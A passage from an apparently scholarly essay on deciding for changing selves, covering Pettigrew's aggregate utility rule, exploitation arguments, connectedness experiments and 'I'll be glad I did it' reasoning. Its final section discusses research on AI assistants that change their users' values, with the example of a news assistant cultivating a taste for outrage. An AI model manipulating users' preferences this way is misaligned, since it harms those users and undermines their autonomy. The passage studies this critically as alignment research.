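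A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second swap and refuse the first. However, Ahmed describes trades that exploit her even if she sees them coming, and we can adapt his example to these weights. Suppose her selves at times 1 and 2 will each get 60 units of pleasure. She is offered two trades:

- At time 0, she can give up 20 units at time 1 for 26 units at time 2. She accepts, because 0.4 × 26 = 10.4 is more than 0.5 × 20 = 10.
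- At time 1, she can give up 30 units at time 2 for 16 units at once. She accepts, because 16 is more than 0.5 × 30 = 15.

Each self ends up with 56 units instead of 60. At time 0, she knows she will accept the later trade whatever she does now. If she refuses the earlier one, her selves will get 76 and 30 units, which she values at 0.5 × 76 + 0.4 × 30 = 50. If she accepts it, they will get 56 each, which she values at 50.4. So she accepts, and she could avoid the loss only by precommitting to refuse the later trade.

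### Ahmed's objection

Ahmed argues that anyone who discounts by connectedness can be exploited in this way, because some psychological links last longer than others. We soon forget most of what we see in a day, but our character traits may last for decades. In his deliberately unrealistic illustration, memories and traits each make up half of a person's links, and she loses 50% of the memories and 20% of the traits every day.

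| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | Share of the previous day's connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.319 | 0.72 |

If connectedness declined exponentially, the figures in the last column would all be the same. They rise because the memories disappear first and leave mostly the longer-lasting traits. Ahmed compares this to a lump of polonium and uranium, which loses atoms quickly until most of the polonium has decayed. He proves that the same thing happens with any mixture of links that decay at different steady rates. Giving continuity some weight of its own doesn't make the decline exponential, since continuity acts like a link that never decays.

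The objection also assumes that the person discounts in the same way at every date, a condition called stationarity. Without this assumption, she could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient as she gets older. For example, she could give each day a weight of 1/(1 + its date), counting from day 0. On day 0, delaying a benefit from day 1 to day 2 would then reduce its value by a third, and delaying it from day 8 to day 9 would reduce its value by a tenth. Each date's weight is fixed, so she would never reverse her preference, even though her discounting isn't exponential. Ahmed sees no reason why having lived longer should make someone care more about her future.

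Pettigrew replies that connectedness itself gives an agent a reason to discount differently on different dates. She will soon forget an ordinary day in March but may vividly remember the September day her first child was born, so she is more connected to her next-day self in September than in March. This shows that rationality doesn't require stationarity, but Pettigrew concedes that stationarity may still hold for some people. Someone whose days are all alike would discount the same way every day, so she would be exploitable if she followed Parfit.

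The objection also threatens Pettigrew's own rule. If Aneri always gives her present self the most weight, as a new recruit she will prefer a police post with some autonomy, and later she may prefer one with less. A trader could charge her to switch each time. She could prevent this by giving all her selves equal weight throughout her life, but Pettigrew thinks this would alienate her from her own decisions, because a barely recognisable self fifty years away would count as much as the self who is choosing.

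### Does being exploitable make someone irrational?

Pettigrew answers that a person can be exploitable without being irrational. He imagines that a friend has a spare ticket each for *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning, Pettigrew prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little for that ticket. By the afternoon, he prefers *In the Heights* and pays to switch, although he could have had that ticket for nothing.

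He would have saved money if he had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if the friend had offered him only one choice, in the morning, that preference would have led him to take the show his actual morning self liked less. So no fixed preference would have served him better in every situation. He also has no particular reason to expect anyone to offer him both of the trades needed to exploit him.

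Philosophers use a similar argument about exploitation to show that our credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. She would accept a pair of bets that lose her money whatever Andi's height. Pettigrew agrees that she is irrational, but he thinks this is because other credences would do better on average across all the bets she might face. We can work out that average because her utilities stay the same. When someone's preferences change, the morning self and the afternoon self would judge the results differently, so we have no single set of utilities with which to calculate an average.

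This makes sense if we think of the two selves as different people. If one office worker pays the caretaker to open a window and a colleague later pays him to close it, the caretaker profits from both, but neither worker has acted irrationally.

The reply works less well for the trades in units of pleasure, because there the selves share a standard for judging the result: every self would rather that the selves at times 1 and 2 got 60 units each than 56 each. Ahmed calls such preferences self-frustrating and concludes only that they are plausibly irrational. A defender of Pettigrew can answer, as Hedden would, that each trade was still the best choice for the self who made it, given what the other would do. If so, the example shows why selves might want to bind one another, but not that either made a mistake.

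People may also face such trades more often than Pettigrew suggests. Ahmed mentions the many people who pay for a year's gym membership and then hardly use it, though overconfidence could explain this too. Someone who knows she discounts this way has a practical reason to be careful about what she signs, even if she isn't irrational.

### Connectedness and patience in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people discount the future in the way Parfit described. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, Bartels and Rips found that people discounted future benefits less when they felt more connected to the self who would receive them. According to Bartels and Urminsky's summary in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), participants in the same research who divided money on someone else's behalf allotted more of it to the time before an event that would change that person's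 identity than to the time after.

Bartels and Urminsky then tried to change how connected people felt. They had 141 students who were about to graduate read either that graduation would radically change the characteristics that made them who they were or that these characteristics would stay the same. The students then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one participant would receive one of their choices. On average, those who read that they would change wanted $67 extra to wait the year, while the others wanted $51.

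The students who expected to change may just have been less sure what they would want to buy. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which some people could wait until the card became usable to choose a shop, while others had to choose at once. People who could choose later were more patient overall, but feeling disconnected reduced patience by about as much in both groups.

In a third experiment, researchers asked 97 students how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would remain stable over the next year. Thinking of ten seemed harder, which made students in that group feel slightly less connected to their future selves. On average, they valued money due in a year at 48% of its face value, compared with 65% for those asked about two. They were also less willing to wait for a $2,000 laptop to get cheaper, buying it 1.8 months sooner on average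 after the researchers allowed for how much they needed one.

In a fourth experiment, with 71 adults, the same method affected how people valued money due in a year but had no significant effect on how they valued money due in a month. Finally, the researchers measured connectedness without trying to change it. Three weeks later, 57 of the participants took a second survey, and those who had felt more connected were more patient, with a correlation of 0.29.

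These results are consistent with one another, but the samples were small and most of the main results were only moderately significant. An earlier study by Shane Frederick found no correlation between connectedness and discounting. Later replications of related work have also had mixed results. FORRT's *To Know and to Care* records a failed replication in 2026 of a 2015 study by Bartels and Urminsky. In the replication, reminding people of other uses for their money made them less willing to buy something, but how connected they felt to their future selves did not change this effect. *Letters to our Future Selves* repeated two experiments in which people wrote to their future selves, and cast doubt on whether this reduced delinquent decisions and risky investments. Neither project repeated the 2011 experiments. In *Me and My Future Self*, Fletcher (2025) still describes accumulating evidence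 that people who feel unlike their future selves put the present first.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that people are right to discount. Parfit's argument depends on how connected two selves actually are, and thinking about ten reasons instead of two can't change how much of someone will survive the year. Bartels and Urminsky note that whether such impatience is justified depends on whether people's beliefs about their connectedness are accurate. The experiments also used gift cards and money, so they show how people discount goods for later selves, not how much weight people would give to a later self whose values they rejected.

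### The Stoic objection

Pettigrew has another reason, not based on memories, to give some later selves less weight. If all selves count equally, a person can often do best by learning to like whatever she ends up with. He calls this the Stoic objection, after the advice to fit one's desires to the world.

Suppose a woman lives under an oppressive government. She can campaign against it and win modest reforms, which her past, present and future selves would all rate at 4. Or she can do nothing and gradually come to approve of it. Her past and present selves would rate that life at 2, but her future self would rate it at 9. If all three selves have equal weight, doing nothing is worth (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, so she should come to approve of the oppression even though she could have reduced it. If her future self has a share w of the total weight, doing nothing is worth 2 + 7w, and campaigning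 is better as long as w is less than 2/7, or about 0.29.

We could avoid this result by giving no weight to values that nobody should have, such as approval of oppression, but that wouldn't help with milder cases. A painter might take a job in advertising, knowing that he will come to care about advertising and stop caring about painting. His later values are acceptable, but his friends may say he has sold out, and wonder how much painting ever meant to him.

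Pettigrew suggests giving a self more weight the closer its values are to those of the present self. To measure how close they are, he would compare the two selves' utilities only for outcomes that the decision might lead to. If they disagree about whether George Eliot should be prime minister, for example, the disagreement doesn't count, because the decision can't make her prime minister.

Similar values don't always come with shared memories. Blandine has nearly all the memories she had two weeks ago, but she no longer loves music. A man of seventy may have forgotten most of his thirties and still care about the same people and causes. Pettigrew treats both memories and values as forms of connection, but someone who uses both has to decide how much each matters.

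Giving less weight to unfamiliar values also makes it harder to outgrow the ones we have. The young man who cares only about status had a reason to go abroad because the values of his later, kinder self counted too. If they get almost no weight because they are so different from his current values, Pettigrew's rule gives nearly the same advice as the rule of present values. To let the young man change without encouraging the painter to sell out, Pettigrew needs weights that fall as values diverge, but not too fast, and he doesn't specify the rate.

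### Fernando and Fernanda

Fernando's binding pension gift shows how these weights might work. In the published book, his retired self would rather have the portraits. Suppose he now rates committing the money to charity at 8 and keeping it at 4, while his retired self would rate them at 3 and 9. If his retired self has weight w and his present self has weight 1 − w, committing the money is worth 8 − 5w and keeping it is worth 4 + 5w. He should commit it if w is less than 0.4.

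Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, and that the similarity between his present and retired values explains why better than shared memories do. If only memories and other such links mattered, w would stay the same however badly the retired man wanted the portraits. If he rated keeping the money at 30 instead of 9, Fernando should then sign only if w were less than 4/31, or about 0.13. With any fixed weight above zero, a retired self with extreme enough utilities would always determine the choice. Pettigrew answers that as the retired man's utilities become more extreme, they also move further from Fernando's present ones, so he gets less weight.

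This works only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose the retired man's weight relative to the present self falls by less than half each time the distance between their values doubles. His influence would then keep growing as his desire for the portraits became stronger, and he would eventually get his way. Pettigrew therefore needs a steeper decline, which would leave very little weight for later selves with radically different values, even if those values are admirable.

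Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* reverses the example with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. If her ratings mirror Fernando's, she should choose the portraits when her retired self's weight is less than 0.4. Her retired self is as far in the future as Fernando's, shares as little with her present self, and has values that differ as much from her current ones. So if Fernando has good reasons to discount his retired self, Fernanda can use them to justify buying the portraits.

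| Reason for giving one self more weight | Fernando | Fernanda |
|---|---|---|
| It is closer in time or more connected to the chooser | Charity | Portraits |
| Its values are closer to the chooser's present ones | Charity | Portraits |
| Its values are morally better | Charity | Charity |

Burri, who would give morally better values more weight, notices that Pettigrew at one point seems to give this as a reason for Fernando to sign. We can't tell from Fernando's case alone which reason justifies signing, because all of them favour charity.

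Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list of reasons without changing his rule. But this freedom to add reasons strengthens the complaint that people can find weights to fit either choice. Burri doesn't think the problem is unique to Pettigrew, and she recommends his book because she believes no work in decision theory could do much better.

Burri's criticism seems right for a single decision like Fernanda's. She may have no idea how much her retired self should count, and that is very nearly the question she started with. Expected utility theory also leaves a good deal to the person choosing. It doesn't tell the learner driver how much to value passing her test, but she probably knows that already.

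The rule is more useful when we compare decisions. If we want both Fernando and Fernanda to give to charity, we must weight his retired self below 0.4 and hers above 0.4. We can't justify the difference by distance, connectedness or similarity of values, because these are the same in both cases. We have to say that the content of the values matters, and then apply that reason even when it favours a choice we dislike. The rule prevents us from discounting a later self as a stranger only when its wishes are inconvenient, but it doesn't tell us which reasons are good.

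Moral quality wouldn't settle every case either, and it matters whose moral opinions a person uses. A young man who despises charity would consider his present values better than his generous later ones, so he would give his present self the extra weight. Fernanda can use Burri's suggestion more easily if she already believes that giving to charity is morally better than buying portraits, even though she would rather have the portraits.

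## Choices that change the values by which they will be judged

Aneri's choice of job, unlike Fernando's choice of pension, will partly determine the values by which she later judges it. She may wonder whether to count her future approval of the job, since she would feel it only because she chose that job.

### Big decisions

In her 1985 essay, Ullmann-Margalit calls such a choice "opting" and gives it four features. It abruptly changes the core of a person's beliefs and values. It is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows both facts when choosing. Finally, the person goes on judging how their life has gone against the option they rejected. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and people who defected from the Eastern bloc. An accident or a death in the family can change someone just as much, but it isn't opting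 because the person didn't choose it.

A convert also changes his life permanently, but he feels he has no choice, and afterwards he condemns his old life. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was closer to a convert than an opter when he went to live among the peasants. An observer can't always tell the difference, because it depends on how the person sees his situation. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so they may have been opting or even making an ordinary decision. A person who drifts takes one small step after another and sees only later that they have committed her to a career or a marriage.

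Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can opt rationally, in the sense of making the best choice. Opting changes how a person sorts and interprets her experience, much as a drawing of a vase can suddenly look like two faces, and so changes the beliefs and desires that a rational choice depends on. A person deciding whether to opt therefore can't work out her new outlook from her old one, which is all she has to reason with. Ullmann-Margalit doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because they could be irrational only if there were a rational way to opt. She leaves open whether they can at least choose reasonably.

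This doubt combines two problems. The first, which also troubles Paul, is that we do not know what we will come to value. A person can reduce this ignorance by gathering evidence. The second is which values to judge the choice by, and it remains even if she predicts her new values perfectly. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how we should judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf we would be answering.

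She suggests breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from an unfamiliar country can first teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family. These steps provide information, but they can also change the person who takes them. After a year abroad, the academic may already have some of an emigrant's values, and she will judge the last step partly by those. The strategy works best when each step informs her more than it changes her. Otherwise she may drift into emigrating when she had meant to decide carefully.

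### "I'll be glad I did it"

The man with the boring friends could have decided by telling himself that he would be glad to have had a child. People often reason like this, and sometimes it seems sensible. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she was torn between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

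The same reasoning looks much worse in one of Pettigrew's cases. Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and a child conceived then won't face that risk. She now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceived now, she would come to love that particular child and would prefer having had it to having had any other. So she could truthfully say, "If I conceive now, I'll be glad I did."

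Following Harman's analysis, we can spell out the inference like this:

1. If Deborah conceives now, she will later prefer having done so, and this preference will be reasonable and not due to misleading evidence.
2. If someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse placed to judge, she should have that preference now.
3. Deborah should therefore prefer to conceive now.
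4. She should therefore conceive now.

Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires, because it resembles van Fraassen's principle about beliefs. She thinks it would be a mistake to save this premise by rejecting the first on the grounds that a mother's love distorts her judgment. A woman who had a child at fourteen may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She can still reasonably be glad that the child she has exists.

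Harman rejects the second premise. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so it makes sense to treat a well-placed later self as an authority on what to believe. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, which does change. At fourteen, the girl doesn't yet love a child she hasn't conceived, so she, like Deborah, lacks the love that will later make the preference reasonable.

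The inference also supports the opposite choice, since Deborah would be just as glad if she waited. Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that either choice is reasonable because Deborah would be glad of either. Harman argues that an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see how much better it would be to wait.

By the aggregate utility rule, Deborah should wait. Suppose she now rates a life with the child she would conceive today at 2, and a life with the later child at 8. Whichever child she has, she will come to rate her life with that child at 10. If her present self has weight α and her later self has weight 1 − α, conceiving now is worth 2α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 8α, and waiting is worth 8α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 2α. Waiting is better whenever α is more than zero, because her two possible later selves would be equally satisfied and so her present preference decides between them. Pettigrew adds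 that the self who had waited would have values closer to her present ones, which, if anything, would be a reason to give that self more weight.

This verdict depends on the assumption that she would be equally satisfied either way. If fear for the sick child made her love it more fiercely, so that she rated that life at 14, conceiving now would be worth 14 − 12α and would be the better choice if α were below 0.4. Harman gives a case that shows the danger of relying on such later attitudes. Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have one. But she would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, and only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't.

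Harman uses Mary's case against the advice to do whatever one will be gladder to have done. Mary's gladness depends on the gap between her rating of the life she has and her rating of the life she gave up, while the aggregate utility rule counts only her rating of the life she has. Suppose that after a fifth child she would rate her life at 7 and a life without that child at −5, and that if she stopped at four she would rate her life at 8 and a life with a fifth at 5. She would be gladder to have had the fifth child, with a gap of 12 points against 3, but the rule compares 7 with 8, which favors stopping. The rule can still favor the fifth child if love raises her rating of the life she has. If she now rates having the child at 3 and stopping at 8, but would later rate life with the child at 14, equal weights give (3 + 14)/2 = 8.5 for the fifth child and (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for stopping.

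Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. Working on the paper will make things better, which is why the person deciding should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is evidence that the choice is right, though it doesn't make the choice right. The evidence loses its force if she knows that her gladness would be unreasonable, based on misleading evidence, or due to attachment to someone. The same is true if she would be glad only because she couldn't identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

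Pettigrew makes the stronger claim that the reasoning always relies on the wrong comparison. Let U₁ be the values a person would later have if she chose option 1, and U₂ those she would have if she chose option 2. Whether she will be glad of option 1 depends on how U₁(1) compares with U₁(2). The aggregate utility rule instead uses U₁(1) and U₂(2), together with her present ratings.

Pettigrew's criticism is compatible with Harman's defence when the choice doesn't change her values. An evening's work won't change them, so U₁ and U₂ are the same function and the two comparisons give the same result. The results differ only when the choice changes her values. Harman and Pettigrew do disagree about a case like Aneri's. Harman imagines someone lazy and rebellious who would come to admire toughness and respect for authority if he joined the Army Reserves, and thinks that his future gladness gives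 him no good argument for joining. Under Pettigrew's rule, that later approval counts for something, though it justifies joining only if it outweighs what he thinks of such a life now.

### Regret either way

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call decisions like Deborah's self-reinforcing, because each option leads to preferences that favour it. Cheragh, a character in one of Pettigrew's examples, faces a self-frustrating decision. She has had a great novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book won't meet them, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

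Harman mentions a principle that Frank Arntzenius discussed in 2008. Under this principle, roughly, one shouldn't do anything one will regret. Cheragh can't follow it. To see what the aggregate utility rule implies, suppose her ratings are as follows.

| Self | Writing the novel | Not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh now | 7 | 4 |
| Cheragh later, if she writes it | 3 | 5 |
| Cheragh later, if she doesn't | 7 | 4 |

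Writing is worth 7α + 3(1 − α) = 3 + 4α, and not writing is worth 4, so she should write the book if α, the weight on her present self, is more than 1/4. Her regrets depend on the 5 in the second row and the 7 in the third, but the rule doesn't use either number, because they are ratings of lives she wouldn't be leading.

As in Aneri's case, under this rule we judge a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, as Bykvist does. But if we apply this test only to the years after Cheragh's decision, we compare 3 with 4 and conclude that she shouldn't write. The rule gives a different answer if her present self has enough weight, because her present enthusiasm for the book then makes up for her later disappointment.

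Pettigrew argues, with an example about food, that it can be reasonable to choose something while knowing that one will prefer the alternative. Pill A would make him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream slightly more. Pill B would make him hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. One menu offers pill A with sorbet, and the other pill B with ice cream. He will prefer ice cream whichever menu he picks, but the one with sorbet is obviously better, because he will love his dessert instead of hating it. A person can also wish for another outcome without thinking that they decided badly. Cheragh may come to wish that she had written nothing and still accept that, given all the values that counted, she was right to write.

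Bykvist's later paper *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* finds a deeper problem for people who think that desires determine what is good for us and preferences determine what is better for us, because the two claims together threaten to be incoherent. Suppose that positive numbers mean a person wants something and negative numbers mean she wants to avoid it. If the person in his marriage example marries, she will rate marriage at 4 and single life at 6. If she doesn't, she will rate marriage at −3 and single life at −5. By the desires she would have in each life, marriage would be good for her and single life bad. But once married, she prefers single life, so single life would be better for her than marriage. A bad life would then be better than a good one. The aggregate utility rule avoids this by ignoring the married woman's opinion of single life, even if she holds it on every day of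 her marriage.

### A pill for contentment

The dessert example is convincing because only taste is at stake. Suppose instead that a woman in a dull job can either retrain, which she rates at 6 now and would still rate at 6 later, or take a pill that makes people content with whatever life they have. She now rates taking the pill and keeping her job at 1, but she would rate it at 10 after taking the pill. If her contented self has weight w and her current self has weight 1 − w, the pill is worth 1 + 9w, which is more than 6 if w is greater than 5/9.

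She could reject the pill by giving that self less weight. But a stronger pill might lead her to rate the same life at 100, and then she should take it if w were greater than 5/99, or about 0.05. As with Fernando's retired self, no fixed weight above zero would lead her to reject every pill, so she would need weights that fall quickly as values diverge.

However, distance between values is a poor guide to what is wrong with the pill. Imagine a woman with depression who rates one life at 2 and another at −2. Treatment would raise both ratings by 8, to 10 and 6, without changing which life she prefers. A different drug would reverse her preference by changing the ratings to −2 and 2. By Pettigrew's measure, her recovered self is about 11.3 units from her present self, while the self with reversed preferences is only about 5.7 units away, so the recovered self would get less weight. Counting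 only the gaps between ratings would avoid this, but it would also give full weight to a self produced by a pill that made every life seem wonderful and left the gaps unchanged.

How the approval came about and whether the person has reasons for it seem more relevant. Harman doesn't count the gladness of someone who happily makes choices that harm her because a drug has warped her perceptions. But people who are content with lives that others would avoid haven't necessarily deceived themselves. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone holds it only because she can't escape the worse option. Barnes denied in 2009 that deaf people who prefer their lives to hearing ones have an adaptive preference. Harman agrees that their preference isn't misguided, and denies only that it shows deafness to be as good as hearing.

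### Choosing for someone else

Harman's main example concerns hearing parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech. If they refuse it, they can expect to love the deaf adult he becomes and to be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes deafness takes more from a life than it adds. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) isn't convinced that it does. She also objects that the parents are considering their own future gladness when they should consider their son's.

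Parents often tell a child, "You'll be glad I made you do it." The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this in 1983, when he described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually recognise their wisdom. Piano lessons are a good example. But Howard retells the story of an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, but his approval doesn't excuse what his father did.

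Rawls drew a general lesson from a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's treatment gives a patient a new philosophical belief and she then endorses both the belief and the treatment. He thought her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist had acted rightly. Howard thinks this goes too far, because all our values have causes, and a pianist may have good reasons for valuing music even though he has them only because of the lessons. She thinks the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one course of action and not those that would follow from the others. The clown's father should also have asked how his son would feel about growing up with unbroken legs.

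The aggregate utility rule already compares the possible futures, but it works less well for small children than for Deborah. Her present preferences stopped her from conceiving too early, but a small child has hardly any preferences about careers, so nearly all the weight would go to the adults he might become. If the clown rated his life at 9, and would have rated a life with sound legs at 8, the rule would favour breaking his legs. Pettigrew designed the rule for people choosing for themselves. A parent also needs moral limits on what she may do to a child, however grateful he might later be.

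Governments and employers can nudge people toward an option without forbidding the others. A common defence of nudging is that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it. In the second, the nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem. In the third, they would be content whichever way the nudge steered them, or would come to prefer an option because of the nudge.

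In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden's reply to Sunstein about a patient called Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Any nudge that changed Thomas's decision would then make him better off by his own later judgment. Sugden thinks Sunstein is wrong to suppose that nudges change preferences. He may be right about a doctor who only draws attention to an operation's benefits. But a nudge toward a life-changing choice can change someone's values indirectly, through the effects of the choice itself. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test of whether people are better off by their own judgment is indeterminate for such choices. They suggest that measures of welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether we can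 compare such different lives.

We could instead use the aggregate utility rule to test whether a nudge steers a person toward the option with the higher decision-making utility for her. Suppose the police and the council each send Aneri a persuasive leaflet. She would later approve of either leaflet, since on Pettigrew's figures she would come to prefer whichever job she took. The police leaflet passes the test only if her present self's weight is below the 5/7 found earlier. Otherwise, the council's leaflet passes.

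This gives the test a definite answer only once someone has chosen the weight, and a police recruiter could always choose one that favoured the police. He should use Aneri's own weights if she has settled on any. If she hasn't, he has no basis for claiming that the rule supports his case, and he would do better to tell her honestly how officers' values change.

### Assistants that influence their users

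A recruiter may send one leaflet, but an AI assistant can influence the same person every day. Earlier, a chess program could rewrite its own utility function. An assistant can leave its own alone and still change its user's. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the move. In their version, the score is

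R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the state before the assistant acts, a is its action, s′ is the state that follows, and θ stands for the user's values. The assistant's actions can change θ, so the user may score the same event differently before and after.

If an assistant can change its user's values, its designers have to decide which values it should serve. Suppose a news assistant can keep recommending careful reporting, which its user would rate at 6 both now and later. Or it can gradually give him a taste for outrage, which he now rates at 1 but would come to rate at 9.

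| Values that judge the result | Careful reporting | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | 6 | 1 |
| Those he ends up with | 6 | 9 |
| An equal average of the two | 6 | 5 |

If his later values are the standard, the assistant should change him. Judging by his starting values protects him here, but it would also stop the assistant from helping him to love music that he now finds dull. Averaging his starting and later ratings protects him only if his taste for outrage stays fairly mild. If he came to rate outrage at 12, it would have the higher average, 6.5 to 6. The assistant could avoid any action that might change his values in a way he would now reject, but almost any recommendation carries some risk of that.

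Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural standards and find that each may allow undesirable influence or make the assistant too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing methods for aligning AI systems with what people want may systematically reward questionable influence when those wants can change.
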